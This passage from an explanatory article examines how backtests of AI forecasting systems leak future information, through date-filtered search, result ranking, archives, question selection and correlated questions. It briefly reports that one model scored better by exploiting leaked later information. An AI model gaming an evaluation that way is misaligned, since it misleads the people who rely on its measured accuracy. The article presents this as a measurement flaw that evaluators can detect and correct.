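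But the pandemic drove those returns, and the researchers themselves say no forecaster in December 2019 could have anticipated it. The remaining advantage over random ranking might come from ordinary skill, luck in a single unusual half-year, or memory that the filter missed. Claims from after the as-of date still accounted for 12.2% of the influence on the rankings.

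## Can web search be restricted to the past?

In the TimeSPEC tests, date-filtered search returned information from after the filter's date limit, even on questions that settled after every model's cutoff. Such filters fail because a web page has several dates, and the one a filter checks may not be when the text the model reads was written.

### Four dates for one page

| Date | What happened then | What today's page or the stored copy may contain |
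|---|---|---|
| Written | The author published the first version | Anything added later |
| Last edited | The publisher last recorded a change | Unrecorded changes, newer sidebars, live prices |
| Indexed | A search engine first listed the page | Anything added later |
| Captured | Somebody stored this copy | Nothing from after that moment |

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search engine's date filter relies on a single estimated date for each web address. The engine bases this estimate on some combination of when the page was created, when the engine first indexed it and what dates appear in the text. If the estimate falls within the limit, the search tool delivers the page as it looks today. For example, Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices passes the filter because its address and indexed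 date stay the same, but its table runs up to whatever day the reader asks for, including the day the forecasting question asks about.

Only the capture date limits everything in a stored copy of a page, including the sidebars. A copy stored on 5 April cannot contain a report of an event on 6 April, even if the publisher's own date is wrong. But a page may be captured long after it is published. Suppose an article appears on 1 March and a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) stores it on 5 April. An evaluator with an as-of date of 10 March has to leave it out, although any forecaster could have read it by then. This error withholds legitimate information from the forecasting system but does not cause leakage.

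### What date filters let through

El Lahib and colleagues, who found the North Korea article described in the first section, measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus, with resolution dates from 2021 to 2025, and treated each one as follows:

1. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries.
2. The researchers ran the queries on Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages.
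3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b received the question, its answer and each page, and scored the page for information from after that day.

This produced 38,879 pages. The same procedure on DuckDuckGo gave 34,454 pages for 389 questions. On both engines, about a third of the pages contained later information. The severity scale starts at 0, for pages with no later information or none that matters to the question. The table shows how many questions had at least one page at or above each level.

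| Score | Meaning | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Related to the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | A major signal, or part of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

For questions with as-of dates in 2021, 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. This is probably because pages about the earlier period have had longer to change.

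El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways the information gets through. The simplest is a page that its owner keeps updating. For the missile question, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed North Korean launches up to 2023. In other cases, an old article appears on a page with newer content around it, as with the 2016 article and its list of related stories.

Some pages themselves show the wrong date. A Council on Foreign Relations web page tracking candidates in the 2020 US election was marked as last updated in 2020, but it mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. This answered a question about whether NATO would gain a member before 2024. An evaluator who checked the date on the page would not have caught the leak.

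A page can also leak the answer by omitting an event. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no such war. The timeline passed the filter even though its web address contains "2025/06". Under the scoring rules, a leak by omission scores at most 3, because a missing entry is weaker evidence than a statement.

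The 41% figure depends on how accurately the model scored the pages. Two people scored 134 of the pages, and the model agreed with them on 76.1%, counting scores of 0 and 1 as the same. Most disagreements were by one step. This accuracy is decent for a single page, but one page in a hundred is enough to make a question count as leaking, so even rare false positives could inflate the figure. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of questions would have at least one false 4 (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). A check of 134 pages is too small to rule out that error rate.

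A forecasting test gives better evidence that the leaks are real. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training data ended, and gave it different groups of the Google pages:

| Pages provided | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
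| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The clean pages made almost no difference to the mean score, but a few leaking pages cut it from 0.24 to about 0.11. A median score of 0.014 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.88. The mean is much higher because the model still got some questions badly wrong even when the pages revealed the answer. The researchers suggest that pages with a score of 3 helped by confirming the others.

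The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer. The drop of about 0.13 therefore applies to questions with a direct leak, and the average over a whole benchmark would be smaller. If 41% of the questions had such a page and the rest were unaffected, the average score would improve by 0.41 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05, which is still twice the gap between the general public and top forecasters on ForecastBench. The improvement may be smaller for a real system, because its search results would mix a few leaking pages with dozens of clean ones, and it might never open the leaking ones.

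The amount of leakage also depends on which model does the searching. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares several language models within a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On its benchmark of prediction-market questions, gpt-oss-120b appeared to be the best, with a Brier score of 0.1076 compared with 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4. But 17.09% of gpt-oss-120b's news queries had returned later information, which affected 57% of the benchmark. The researchers call its score a mirage and say the model was better than the others at exploiting leaks.

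### When the order of results gives the answer away

Search results can leak later information even if every page is old and unchanged. Google ranks old pages with today's software, which reflects what people now consider important. Paleka and colleagues credit the writer Gwern Branwen with the hypothesis that articles that became significant after the as-of date may now rank higher than they did then.

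Suppose two columnists disagree in January about whether a bank will fail, and in March it does. People link to the column that was right and forget the other. A search run after the failure but limited to pages from January then puts the correct column at the top and the other on page five. A model that reads only the top results will lean towards predicting that the bank will fail. No date check can catch this leak, because both columns are from January.

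Paleka and colleagues tried some searches that might show the effect. When they searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, the first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was an article on how the Electoral College works, which they think matches the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 prominently returned results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic.

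The page with the wrong date is a proven leak. So is a result that Paleka and colleagues found for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, which was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. They acknowledge that the effect on ranking is an inference. Proving it would require a record of what the same search returned in 2018. The Electoral College article could also have appeared without a leak, because Congress normally counts the electoral votes on 6 January after a presidential election. The examples do not show how much such a ranking would improve a forecaster's score.

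To avoid the problem, Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with an older embedding model, which turns texts into numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. Either method would probably return less relevant results.

### Checking the results with a second model

Evaluators who want to keep the live web can have a second model look for leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combines four layers of defence:

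- The search engine's own date filter removes most of the later pages.
- A language model checks the remaining results for leaks.
- Data tools return figures only up to the as-of date.
- The system blocks pages that record the answer, such as the question's own page on Manifold.

The date filter is still useful, because without it the second model would have to discard most of the search results. Used alone, however, the filter can increase leakage. In *TEMPO* (2026), when Qwen3-30B ranked shares by expected return, its measured leakage was 5.4% with an instruction to ignore later events and 9.8% with date-filtered search.

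Alur and colleagues had seen search tools return information from after the date limit, so they used a second model to check for leaks after the forecasts were made. A search about the fashion company Tapestry, with a date limit of 21 July 2024, returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a financial website. A question about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi brought up current Wikipedia text, which said he had passed a rating of 2800 in December 2024.

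Their checking model reads the search results and the forecaster's reasoning and flags any sign of later knowledge. The researchers reviewed 502 of its decisions by hand:

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Four out of five flags were false alarms, and the model missed 9 of the 25 leaks. Alur and colleagues emphasise that unflagged responses were almost always clean (412 of 421), but this is largely because leaks were rare.

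Across 4,411 responses, the model raised 236 flags. The researchers estimate that 47 of these were real leaks and that the model missed another 26, so that about 1.65% of all responses leaked. This may be too low. Flagged responses make up 16% of the sample they reviewed but only 5% of the total, which suggests that the sample contains extra flagged cases. If so, the number of missed leaks should be estimated from the unflagged responses alone:

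9/421 × 4,175 ≈ 89

The total would then be about 136 leaks, or 3.1%.

Removing every flagged response raised the system's Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every question with at least five flags gave 0.1166. Both changes are far smaller than the differences between good forecasters, but all three scores still include the leaks that the checking model missed.

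Chai and colleagues filter search results before the forecasting model reads them. They tested five models on 61 past questions. With unrestricted web access, the models scored between 48 and 69 on a scale from 0 to 100. With the filter, they scored 25 to 37 points lower. The drop shows how easily an agent can look up answers on the open web. It doesn't measure how much a date filter would miss, because the unfiltered runs had no date limit.

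Their filter also receives the correct answer and removes anything that strongly implies it, which can include legitimate evidence. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) describe a prediction of award nominations that the filter withheld because it matched the outcome, although it was published two days before the announcement and a forecaster at the time could have read it. If a filter removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones, the remaining evidence points away from the answer and the test becomes unfairly hard.

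Wang and colleagues do not give their reviewing model the question or the answer. The model judges only whether the text was public before the as-of date, and it withholds the whole page if that is unclear. The search engine's titles and snippets are also withheld from the forecaster, because the engine generates them today, after the as-of date. The model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages again with more effort, it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them. In this second review, it judged that 14 pages (0.5%) it had previously let through revealed later information. If such pages are spread evenly, an agent whose searches return 50 candidate pages has about a one in five chance of receiving at least one.

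Even a perfect filter would not reproduce what a forecaster could have read at the time. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have contained misleading information before its publisher updated it. That information could have misled a forecaster then, but a filter that removes the updated version also keeps the system from being misled, which makes the system look better than it would have been. The test can only avoid this problem by using a copy of the original article.

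### Searching copies made at the time

The most limited remedy is to search only sources with reliable dates, such as Wikipedia and established news services. Wikipedia works well because it keeps every revision with a timestamp, so an evaluator can retrieve an article as it stood on any day. News sites rarely publish their revision histories, so even an article with a reliable publication date may have changed since then.

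A frozen archive can restrict search to the past, but it requires planning, because nobody can go back and capture pages for a date that has passed. The forecasting company FutureSearch built one called Bench to the Future. Its *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that research agents collected 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses for each question while the question was still open. The forecasting model later searches the stored pages and has no internet access. The first set had about 150 questions and the second has 1,500, with some 15 million addresses.

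Limiting search to an archive can also still leak later information through the ranking of results. According to Wang and colleagues, the search tool for Bench to the Future orders results with a live Google search and then drops any page that is not in the archive. Its developers acknowledge that this may leak later information.

Other researchers use archives collected for another purpose, which lets them choose questions afterwards. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and the test environment FABench (Wang and colleagues) both use CC-News, a continuous collection of news pages by the nonprofit Common Crawl. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit posts.

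| Archive | Contents | Date that decides access | What orders the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | 10,000–20,000 web addresses per question | Capture, while the question was open | Live Google search |
| Forecast-Dojo | 18.8 million news articles | Publication, edit or capture | Embedding model from 2025 |
| FABench | 20.1 million news captures and 684 Wikipedia revisions | Capture, or time of the revision | Word matching, using only earlier documents |
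| Hindcast | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Creation of the post | Embedding model from 2025 |

The embedding models are less of a worry than Google because they predate most of the tests' as-of dates, which fall in 2026.

An agent that can run programs needs stricter isolation. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays news day by day for 330 questions, therefore disables web search and download commands and blocks access to any folder with later articles.

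FABench combines its archive with the reviewed web pages described above. Its first 287 questions have an as-of date of 1 July 2026. Search improved the Brier scores of all eight models tested, and the leading ones reached about 0.18. Scores also improved when the models searched only the archive, so pages that the reviewer wrongly let through cannot explain all of the improvement.

Forecast-Dojo relies on weaker dates. It dates 58.6% of its articles by publication, 28.3% by their last recorded edit and only 13.1% by when Common Crawl captured them. An article dated by publication or last recorded edit can contain news from after its assigned date if the publisher changed it before the capture and did not record the change.

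Ye, Wang and colleagues add two safeguards. They leave at least two days between the last forecast and the market's recorded close, though a disputed market can stay open for more than two days after news of the outcome. They also have a model check 15 relevant articles per event for leaks, and they drop the event if it finds one. But the forecasting agent can search for other articles, which nobody has checked.

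The study tested 12 models on 230 events, with forecasts at several dates for each event. (Its Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.) Search and the other research tools improved every model. The best reached 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. Without tools, the average score stayed near 0.77 throughout. With them, it improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's forecasts to 0.606 in the last third, while the market improved from 0.597 to 0.438. If the archive had been leaking many answers near the end, the models would probably have improved faster than the market, but smaller leaks are still possible.

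### How Hindcast enforces its cutoff

Hindcast has the simplest rule of these systems, because each Reddit post has an exact creation time. The archive covers 20 Reddit communities from January 2024 to January 2026. The rule works like this:

1. The archive stores each post once. Later edits and deletions on Reddit do not change the copy.
2. Each prediction market gets an as-of date, *t₀*. This is the day before the market closes or 31 January 2026, the last day of the archive, whichever is earlier.
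3. Every request from the forecasting model carries *t₀*, whether it searches for posts or looks up a comment, a thread or an author's history.
4. For a search, the database opens only the monthly sections up to the month of *t₀*.
5. For every request, it returns only posts that meet the condition: creation time < *t₀*.

Step 5 is the only protection against leaks from posts made in the month of *t₀* itself, where the answer is most likely to appear. Ye, Dineen and colleagues say that a search could leak only if steps 4 and 5 both failed on the same post, but that is true only of posts from later months. Step 5 is still far more dependable than a search engine's estimate, because it compares two exact times.

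They tested nine open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions, with and without access to the archive. Access improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the best result, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 got worse, going from 0.256 to 0.318. The researchers suspect that its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

The benefit of Reddit access varied by topic. Across the eight models with detailed records, it corrected 16 more answers than it spoiled in sports and 12 more in awards, but in entertainment it spoiled 31 more than it corrected. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would top the American charts that week. The answer is nearly always No, and models without Reddit usually answered correctly. Models with access treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence and changed their answers.

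### What Hindcast leaves open

The creation-time rule excludes posts created after *t₀*, but *t₀* itself may be too late. It is set by counting back from the market's close, which can come well after the first public report of the result. The researchers write that on sports, awards and price questions, "an agent that has found the right thread can read the answer back". They may mean only that the evidence was clear, but they could also be describing a thread that reported the result.

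This is less worrying because most of the markets closed after the archive ends, so their as-of date is 31 January, and the median gap between as-of date and close is 23 days. The researchers also repeated the test for two models with *t₀* at different points in each market's life. Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time when it could read only up to a quarter of the way through, and 63.4% when it could read up to the end. If late reports of the outcome explained much of the benefit, the earlier cutoff should have reduced accuracy more.

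Votes on Reddit posts can also let in later information. To keep the archive readable, the researchers dropped every post and comment with a score below 5. A new post starts with one vote, so it needs more votes to reach 5, and some of them may date from after *t₀*. Suppose two people make opposite predictions on 30 January and the event proves one of them right on 2 February. Readers may then vote for the correct prediction, which stays in the archive, while the other is dropped, even though both have valid creation times. This is a stronger form of the ranking problem, because the losing post disappears altogether. How much it matters depends on how long after posting the scores were recorded and how many votes come that late. Using the vote count at *t₀* would avoid the problem.

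The choice of questions is the most serious of the three issues. Before the test, a language model with access to each market's outcome searched the archive for evidence and rated how strongly the posts supported that outcome. The researchers kept only markets rated "strong", then chose among these to balance topics and the numbers of Yes and No answers. They required strong evidence because a market that Reddit users never discussed cannot test a model's use of Reddit. But this procedure also tends to remove markets where Reddit posts pointed to the wrong outcome.

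A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Reddit leans towards the right answer on 60 of 100 markets and towards the wrong one on 40, and a model always gives Reddit's favoured side a probability of 0.8. Its Brier score is 0.04 when Reddit is right and 0.64 when it is wrong:

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

That is worse than answering 0.5 every time. If the evaluator keeps only the 60 markets where Reddit was right, the same model scores 0.04 and appears very accurate.

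Hindcast's selection is less extreme, since Reddit still misled the models on many of the entertainment questions. But its results cannot show how much Reddit would help on markets selected without knowledge of their outcomes. The selection distorts a comparison between two models on the same questions less, though it still favours a model that relies uncritically on what it reads. Forecast-Dojo also drops events with too little evidence in its archive, but the model that makes this decision does not receive the outcome. It judges whether the articles are sufficient for an informed forecast, so an event can stay in the test even if the articles point to the wrong outcome.

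## Can the choice of questions reveal the answers?

Even if every date is right and the model has no search tool, the list of questions can leak the answers. A backtest includes only questions that could be graded by the time of the test, and for some of them, only one answer could have been confirmed by then. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage.

They give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator building a backtest in 2025 might well pick it, since she died in 2022 and the answer is No. But she would have turned 100 in April 2026, so nobody could have graded the question Yes by 2025. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore answer No without knowing anything about her health. By May 2026 the question was fair, because an evaluator could have confirmed either answer.

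### Why early answers are usually Yes

The leaked answer is more often Yes, because a question like "Will X happen by December?" can resolve Yes on any day but usually resolves No only at the deadline. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that many questions, such as whether a prominent figure will leave office, have this property.

Suppose 100 questions of this kind open on 1 January with a deadline of 31 December. Twenty of the events happen by the end of June, and another 20 later in the year. An evaluator who collects the questions resolved by the end of June gets 20, all with the answer Yes. The table compares the Brier scores (lower is better) of a forecaster who gives every question the correct probability of 0.4 and one who always answers 1.

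| Test set | Share of Yes | Always 0.4 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions resolved by June | 100% | 0.36 | 0 |
| All 100 questions, after the deadline | 40% | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The worse forecaster ranks first on the June set. A model whose prompt gives the date as 1 January may have no information about when the test takes place, and so may not exploit this. But developers who tune a system on such questions will find that higher probabilities score better, and may adopt them without knowing why they do.

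The choice of questions can also make honest forecasters look biased. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low as long as some deadlines were still in the future.

The effect also appears in real data. Of 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024, 35 had deadlines after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They captured it in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the observed frequency of Yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

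### As-of dates that depend on the answer

An evaluator's choice of as-of dates can also reveal answers. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question that opened on 17 April 2023 and asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by 30 April. The rocket lifted off on 20 April. If the evaluator always sets the as-of date one day before resolution, this question gets 19 April, while a question with the same deadline that resolves No gets 29 April. A model can then infer from an as-of date 11 days before the deadline that the answer is Yes.

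Halawi and colleagues therefore space five as-of dates between the opening and the scheduled close, whenever the question resolves. If *D* is the number of days between the two, the *k*th date comes

(*D* − 1)^(*k*/5) days after the opening.

For Starship, *D* is 13, so the dates fall about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after the opening. The researchers then drop any date after the resolution, which leaves the first two. Dropping the later dates does not leak the answer, because a forecaster on either of the first two could not tell that the others would be dropped.

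### Selecting by deadline

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which an evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. In practice, this means three things:

1. Choose questions by their scheduled deadline, not by when they resolved.
2. After the last deadline, wait long enough for No answers and disputes to go through.
3. Keep every question whose deadline falls in the chosen period, including those that settled early.

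The third step matters because selecting by resolution date can also favour No. *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai et al., 2025) started from all Polymarket questions that resolved in January 2025. A question with a deadline at the end of that month could be included only if the event had not happened before January. If the as-of date is in November, the question's inclusion reveals that the event will not happen for several weeks.

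In a version of this dataset with questions resolved by August 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% were trivial to answer for someone who knew they had resolved by then. In the dataset by Halawi and colleagues, the share was at least 3.8%. One of those questions asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036.

As in the first section's example, knowing 10% of the answers can improve a score by as much as the gap between the general public and top forecasters on ForecastBench. But Paleka and colleagues did not show that any model had benefited in this way.

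Selecting questions by deadline means either discarding some whose answers are known or waiting for their deadlines to pass. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, and nobody can grade those fully until 2038. Lehmann prefers to collect a separate probability for each part of the period, so that evaluators can score the part that has passed. Similarly, in July evaluators could ask the 100 questions above with a new deadline of 30 June, which would give 20 Yes and 80 No answers. But the original crowd forecasts would no longer apply, because they were for the December deadline.

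*ForecastBench* (2024) keeps unresolved market questions in the test and scores forecasts on them against the previous day's crowd forecast. This avoids selecting questions by whether they have resolved, but Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can score well by looking up the crowd forecast and copying it.

The bias can return when evaluators analyse the results. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against grouping forecasts by how long the event actually took to happen, because the short group then consists of events that happened early. To compare scores for short and long horizons, evaluators should group them by deadline instead.

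Requiring a minimum gap between the as-of date and the answer causes a milder version of this problem. It removes questions about events that happen within the gap, all of which resolve Yes. If 4 of the 40 events in the example happen that soon, dropping them lowers the share of Yes answers from 40% to 37.5% (36 of 96). The evaluator can avoid misleading the forecaster by stating in the question that the event has not happened by the end of the gap.

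### Questions written from later news

Because suitable questions are scarce, some researchers have language models write them from news published after the as-of date. Dai, Teehan and Ren built the Daily Oracle benchmark this way in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024). For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, a model received six articles and wrote yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the events in them. After filtering, 31,510 questions remained.

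Newspapers mostly report things that happened. They may report that schools in Nevada closed, for example, but will not report that schools in Washington stayed open. As Dai, Teehan and Ren acknowledge, questions written from articles are therefore more likely to be about events that occurred.

They also contain details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would put the probability near zero. But someone who knows how the question came about would answer Yes, because probably nobody would ask unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

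Other questions never get written. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model that generates questions from later news is unlikely to produce one about the company's third-quarter revenue that year. The question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the answer would have been zero. This is a form of survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only what lasted. It makes the future look more orderly in the backtest than it would have looked to a forecaster in 2024.

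To find out how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to pick the right answer from the question text alone. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, whose outcomes it could not have learned.

| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy of the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes-or-no | 50% | Over 80% |
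| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | Up to 80% |
| Four options, rewritten with a newer model and better prompts | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |

This is strong evidence that the wording contains shortcuts, but it does not show that the large models in the original study used them. None of the eight models that Dai, Teehan and Ren tested correctly answered more than 65% of the yes-or-no questions from 2024. The small model had the advantage of training on thousands of similar questions. The danger is therefore greatest for systems trained on questions from the same source as the test.

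Sometimes the question states the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions from news. They found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the exact answer, although they had told the model not to include it. They rewrote or removed these questions. Their forecasting model got worse when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions but improved when trained on the cleaned ones.

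### Are there enough questions without hindsight?

The best argument for writing questions afterwards is that it produces enough of them. Halawi and colleagues collected 48,754 questions from five forecasting platforms, but only 5,516 remained after they removed unsuitable ones and split the rest by date. Of those, 914 were for testing. Chandak and colleagues obtained about 52,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. They needed that many for training, and their results kept improving as they added more.

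The advantage is smaller for testing because test questions have to be of higher quality. *FutureSim* started with more than 10,000 articles and ended with 330 questions.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the number of questions high while removing the hints. Daily Oracle's question-writer must produce one Yes question and one No question from each article, so always answering Yes does no better than chance. But the article reports only what happened, so the writer often has to resort to contrived wording to get a No. One question asks whether the key witness in Donald Trump's hush-money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen", which strongly suggests that the witness is Cohen. Balancing the answers does not remove such shortcuts, since the small model was over 80% accurate on a set with equal numbers of Yes and No answers.

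Balancing also makes the questions less realistic. Of the 3,427 resolved Polymarket questions that Ye and colleagues considered for Hindcast, 83% had the answer No. A forecaster who has correctly learned to expect No most of the time does badly on a set that is half Yes.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) changes the place or the people in a question and keeps the rest, so an article about schools closing in Nevada could also lead to a question about schools closing in Washington. This is better than twisting the original question, because the Yes and No questions have the same form. The evaluator has to check each new answer separately, since schools in Washington may have closed too. The method also does little to fix overly specific questions, because a question about a trash can on another street is just as odd.

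Chandak and colleagues use open-ended questions, which can't be answered by guessing Yes or No. The wording can still reveal that something will happen. One of their examples asks in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. A forecaster who had thought such a purchase unlikely would learn from the question to expect one.

A more thorough fix is to hide the later news from the question-writer. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) freezes a collection of news at the as-of date and generates questions from that alone. A separate model with access to later news then finds the answers. This produced 5,620 questions, which suggests that a fairly large set can be written without hindsight. The method depends on the articles' publication dates being right. The training data of the model that writes the questions should also end by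 the as-of date, or the model may have learned which topics later became important.

Some selection remains because Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the second model cannot answer confidently. The answers to these questions are more likely to be No, because there is often no report when an event doesn't happen. Suppose the answer is Yes for 30 of 100 questions and No for 70, and the model is confident about 28 of the Yes questions and 42 of the No questions. Discarding the rest raises the share of Yes answers from 30% to 40%.

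Writing the questions before the events avoids hindsight. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in about a week around the start of October 2025. They screened the questions in advance for whether an agent would be able to find the answer, and graded them in mid-January, after every deadline had passed. The answer was Yes for 29.1%, close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus, and they voided only five questions.

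So evaluators can get well over a thousand questions without hindsight, but they have to wait three or four months. They also have to replace the set once newer models have trained on news from those months.

Obscure questions whose answer is No are still hard to grade. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The grading agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had happened. Dropping such questions would bring back the bias towards Yes, so someone has to check the list itself.

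## What if one announcement settles many questions, or several arrive together?

An event study attributes a price movement to one announcement, which works only if no other important news arrived in the same window. If a company wins an award and reports record profits on the same day, researchers cannot tell from the share price how much each contributed. They call the other news a confounding event.

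McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, found that only 11 of 29 event studies in three leading management journals reported checking for this, and two of those checks covered only the days next to the event. Many of the windows were long, with some reaching 181 trading days, or about nine months.

They then reran three analyses of how investors react to companies' social conduct, leaving out every company that had other important news in the *Wall Street Journal* during the window. They found 367 such news items. Polaroid, for example, announced a new film on the day it received an award for its affirmative action programme, and McDonnell Douglas won a $298 million contract on the day of its award.

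| Event studied | Window | Abnormal return, all companies | Abnormal return, companies without other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from South Africa | 11 days | −2.43% (39 companies) | −1.03% (19) |
| Withdrawal from South Africa | 41 days | −5.46% (39) | No companies left |
| Affirmative action award | 3 days | +0.98% (34) | +0.04% (22) |
| Found guilty of discrimination | 3 days | −0.47% (35) | +0.23% (21) |

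None of the remaining effects was statistically significant, partly because effects are harder to detect in smaller samples, but the effects also shrank or changed sign. McWilliams and Siegel conclude only that these studies cannot show a reaction from investors, not that investors ignore such conduct. They also mention another study of withdrawals from South Africa, which found that share prices rose.

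### Three remedies and their costs

McWilliams and Siegel dropped the affected companies. This is simple, but it can use up the sample, as it did for the 41-day window. It also tends to remove large companies, which make news most often.

A shorter window keeps more of the sample. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, 2005) studies how American share and bond prices react to Federal Reserve decisions, using a window from 10 minutes before each announcement to 20 minutes after. The window had to be this narrow because in the early 1990s the Federal Reserve sometimes cut interest rates a few hours after a weak employment report. On 4 September 1992 the report came out at 8:30, traders at once began to expect a cut, and the cut became known at 11:30. The interest rate was 0.22 percentage points lower than traders had expected when measured over the whole day, but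 the half-hour window showed no surprise.

Across all the decisions from 1990 to 2004, surprises about the interest rate explained 36% of the variation in share prices within the half-hour window, compared with 12% over the whole day. Much of this gap came from a few dates. The half-hour and whole-day measures of surprise differed by more than 0.10 points only five times, always on the day of an employment report. But a narrow window requires announcement times accurate to the minute, and it misses anything that leaked earlier.

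Even a very short window cannot separate two pieces of news in the same announcement. On 28 January 2004 the Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged, as expected, but dropped a phrase saying that it could keep rates low for "a considerable period". Yields on five-year government bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points within half an hour. Gürkaynak and colleagues therefore used a model to split each announcement into a surprise about the current rate and a change in the path that traders expected over the next year. The second part accounted for 75–90% of the movement in five- and ten-year yields that the model could explain. This approach keeps every observation, but it needs many announcements and an assumption about how to divide each one.

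McWilliams and Siegel list one more option from earlier research, which is to group companies that experienced the same confounding event. This option is the most important one for forecasting tests, because a single piece of news often settles many of their questions.

### One strike and eighteen markets

A week before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket had 25 open markets on whether a strike would happen by a given date. Seven had deadlines before the strike and resolved No. The strike settled the other 18 as Yes.

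Suppose a test of 100 questions includes these 18, and two systems do equally well on the other 82. Their ranking then depends on one event. On the strike markets, the first system always answers 0.9 and the second 0.6. They score 0.01 and 0.16, so the first leads by 0.15 × 18/100 = 0.027 overall, slightly more than the gap between the general public and top forecasters on ForecastBench. If no strike had happened by the last deadline, they would have scored 0.81 and 0.36, and the first would have trailed by 0.081.

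The effective sample size is the number of unrelated questions that would give an equally precise average. For *n* questions in groups of *m*, where *r* is the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same group,

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The 18 markets form one group. If the correlation is 0.9, they count for

18 / (1 + 17 × 0.9) = 18 / 16.3 ≈ 1.1

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and markets with distant deadlines may be less closely related. But a correlation of 0.5 still gives the equivalent of only 1.9 independent questions, and 0.2 gives 4.1. Adding markets does not help either, since all 63 deadlines Polymarket listed for this question over the year would still count for 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9.

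The strike markets also make the rest of the test less informative, because a plain average gives one event 18% of the weight. For groups of unequal size, with *N* questions in total, the formula becomes

effective sample size = *N*² / (*N* + *r* × the sum of *m*(*m* − 1) over all groups)

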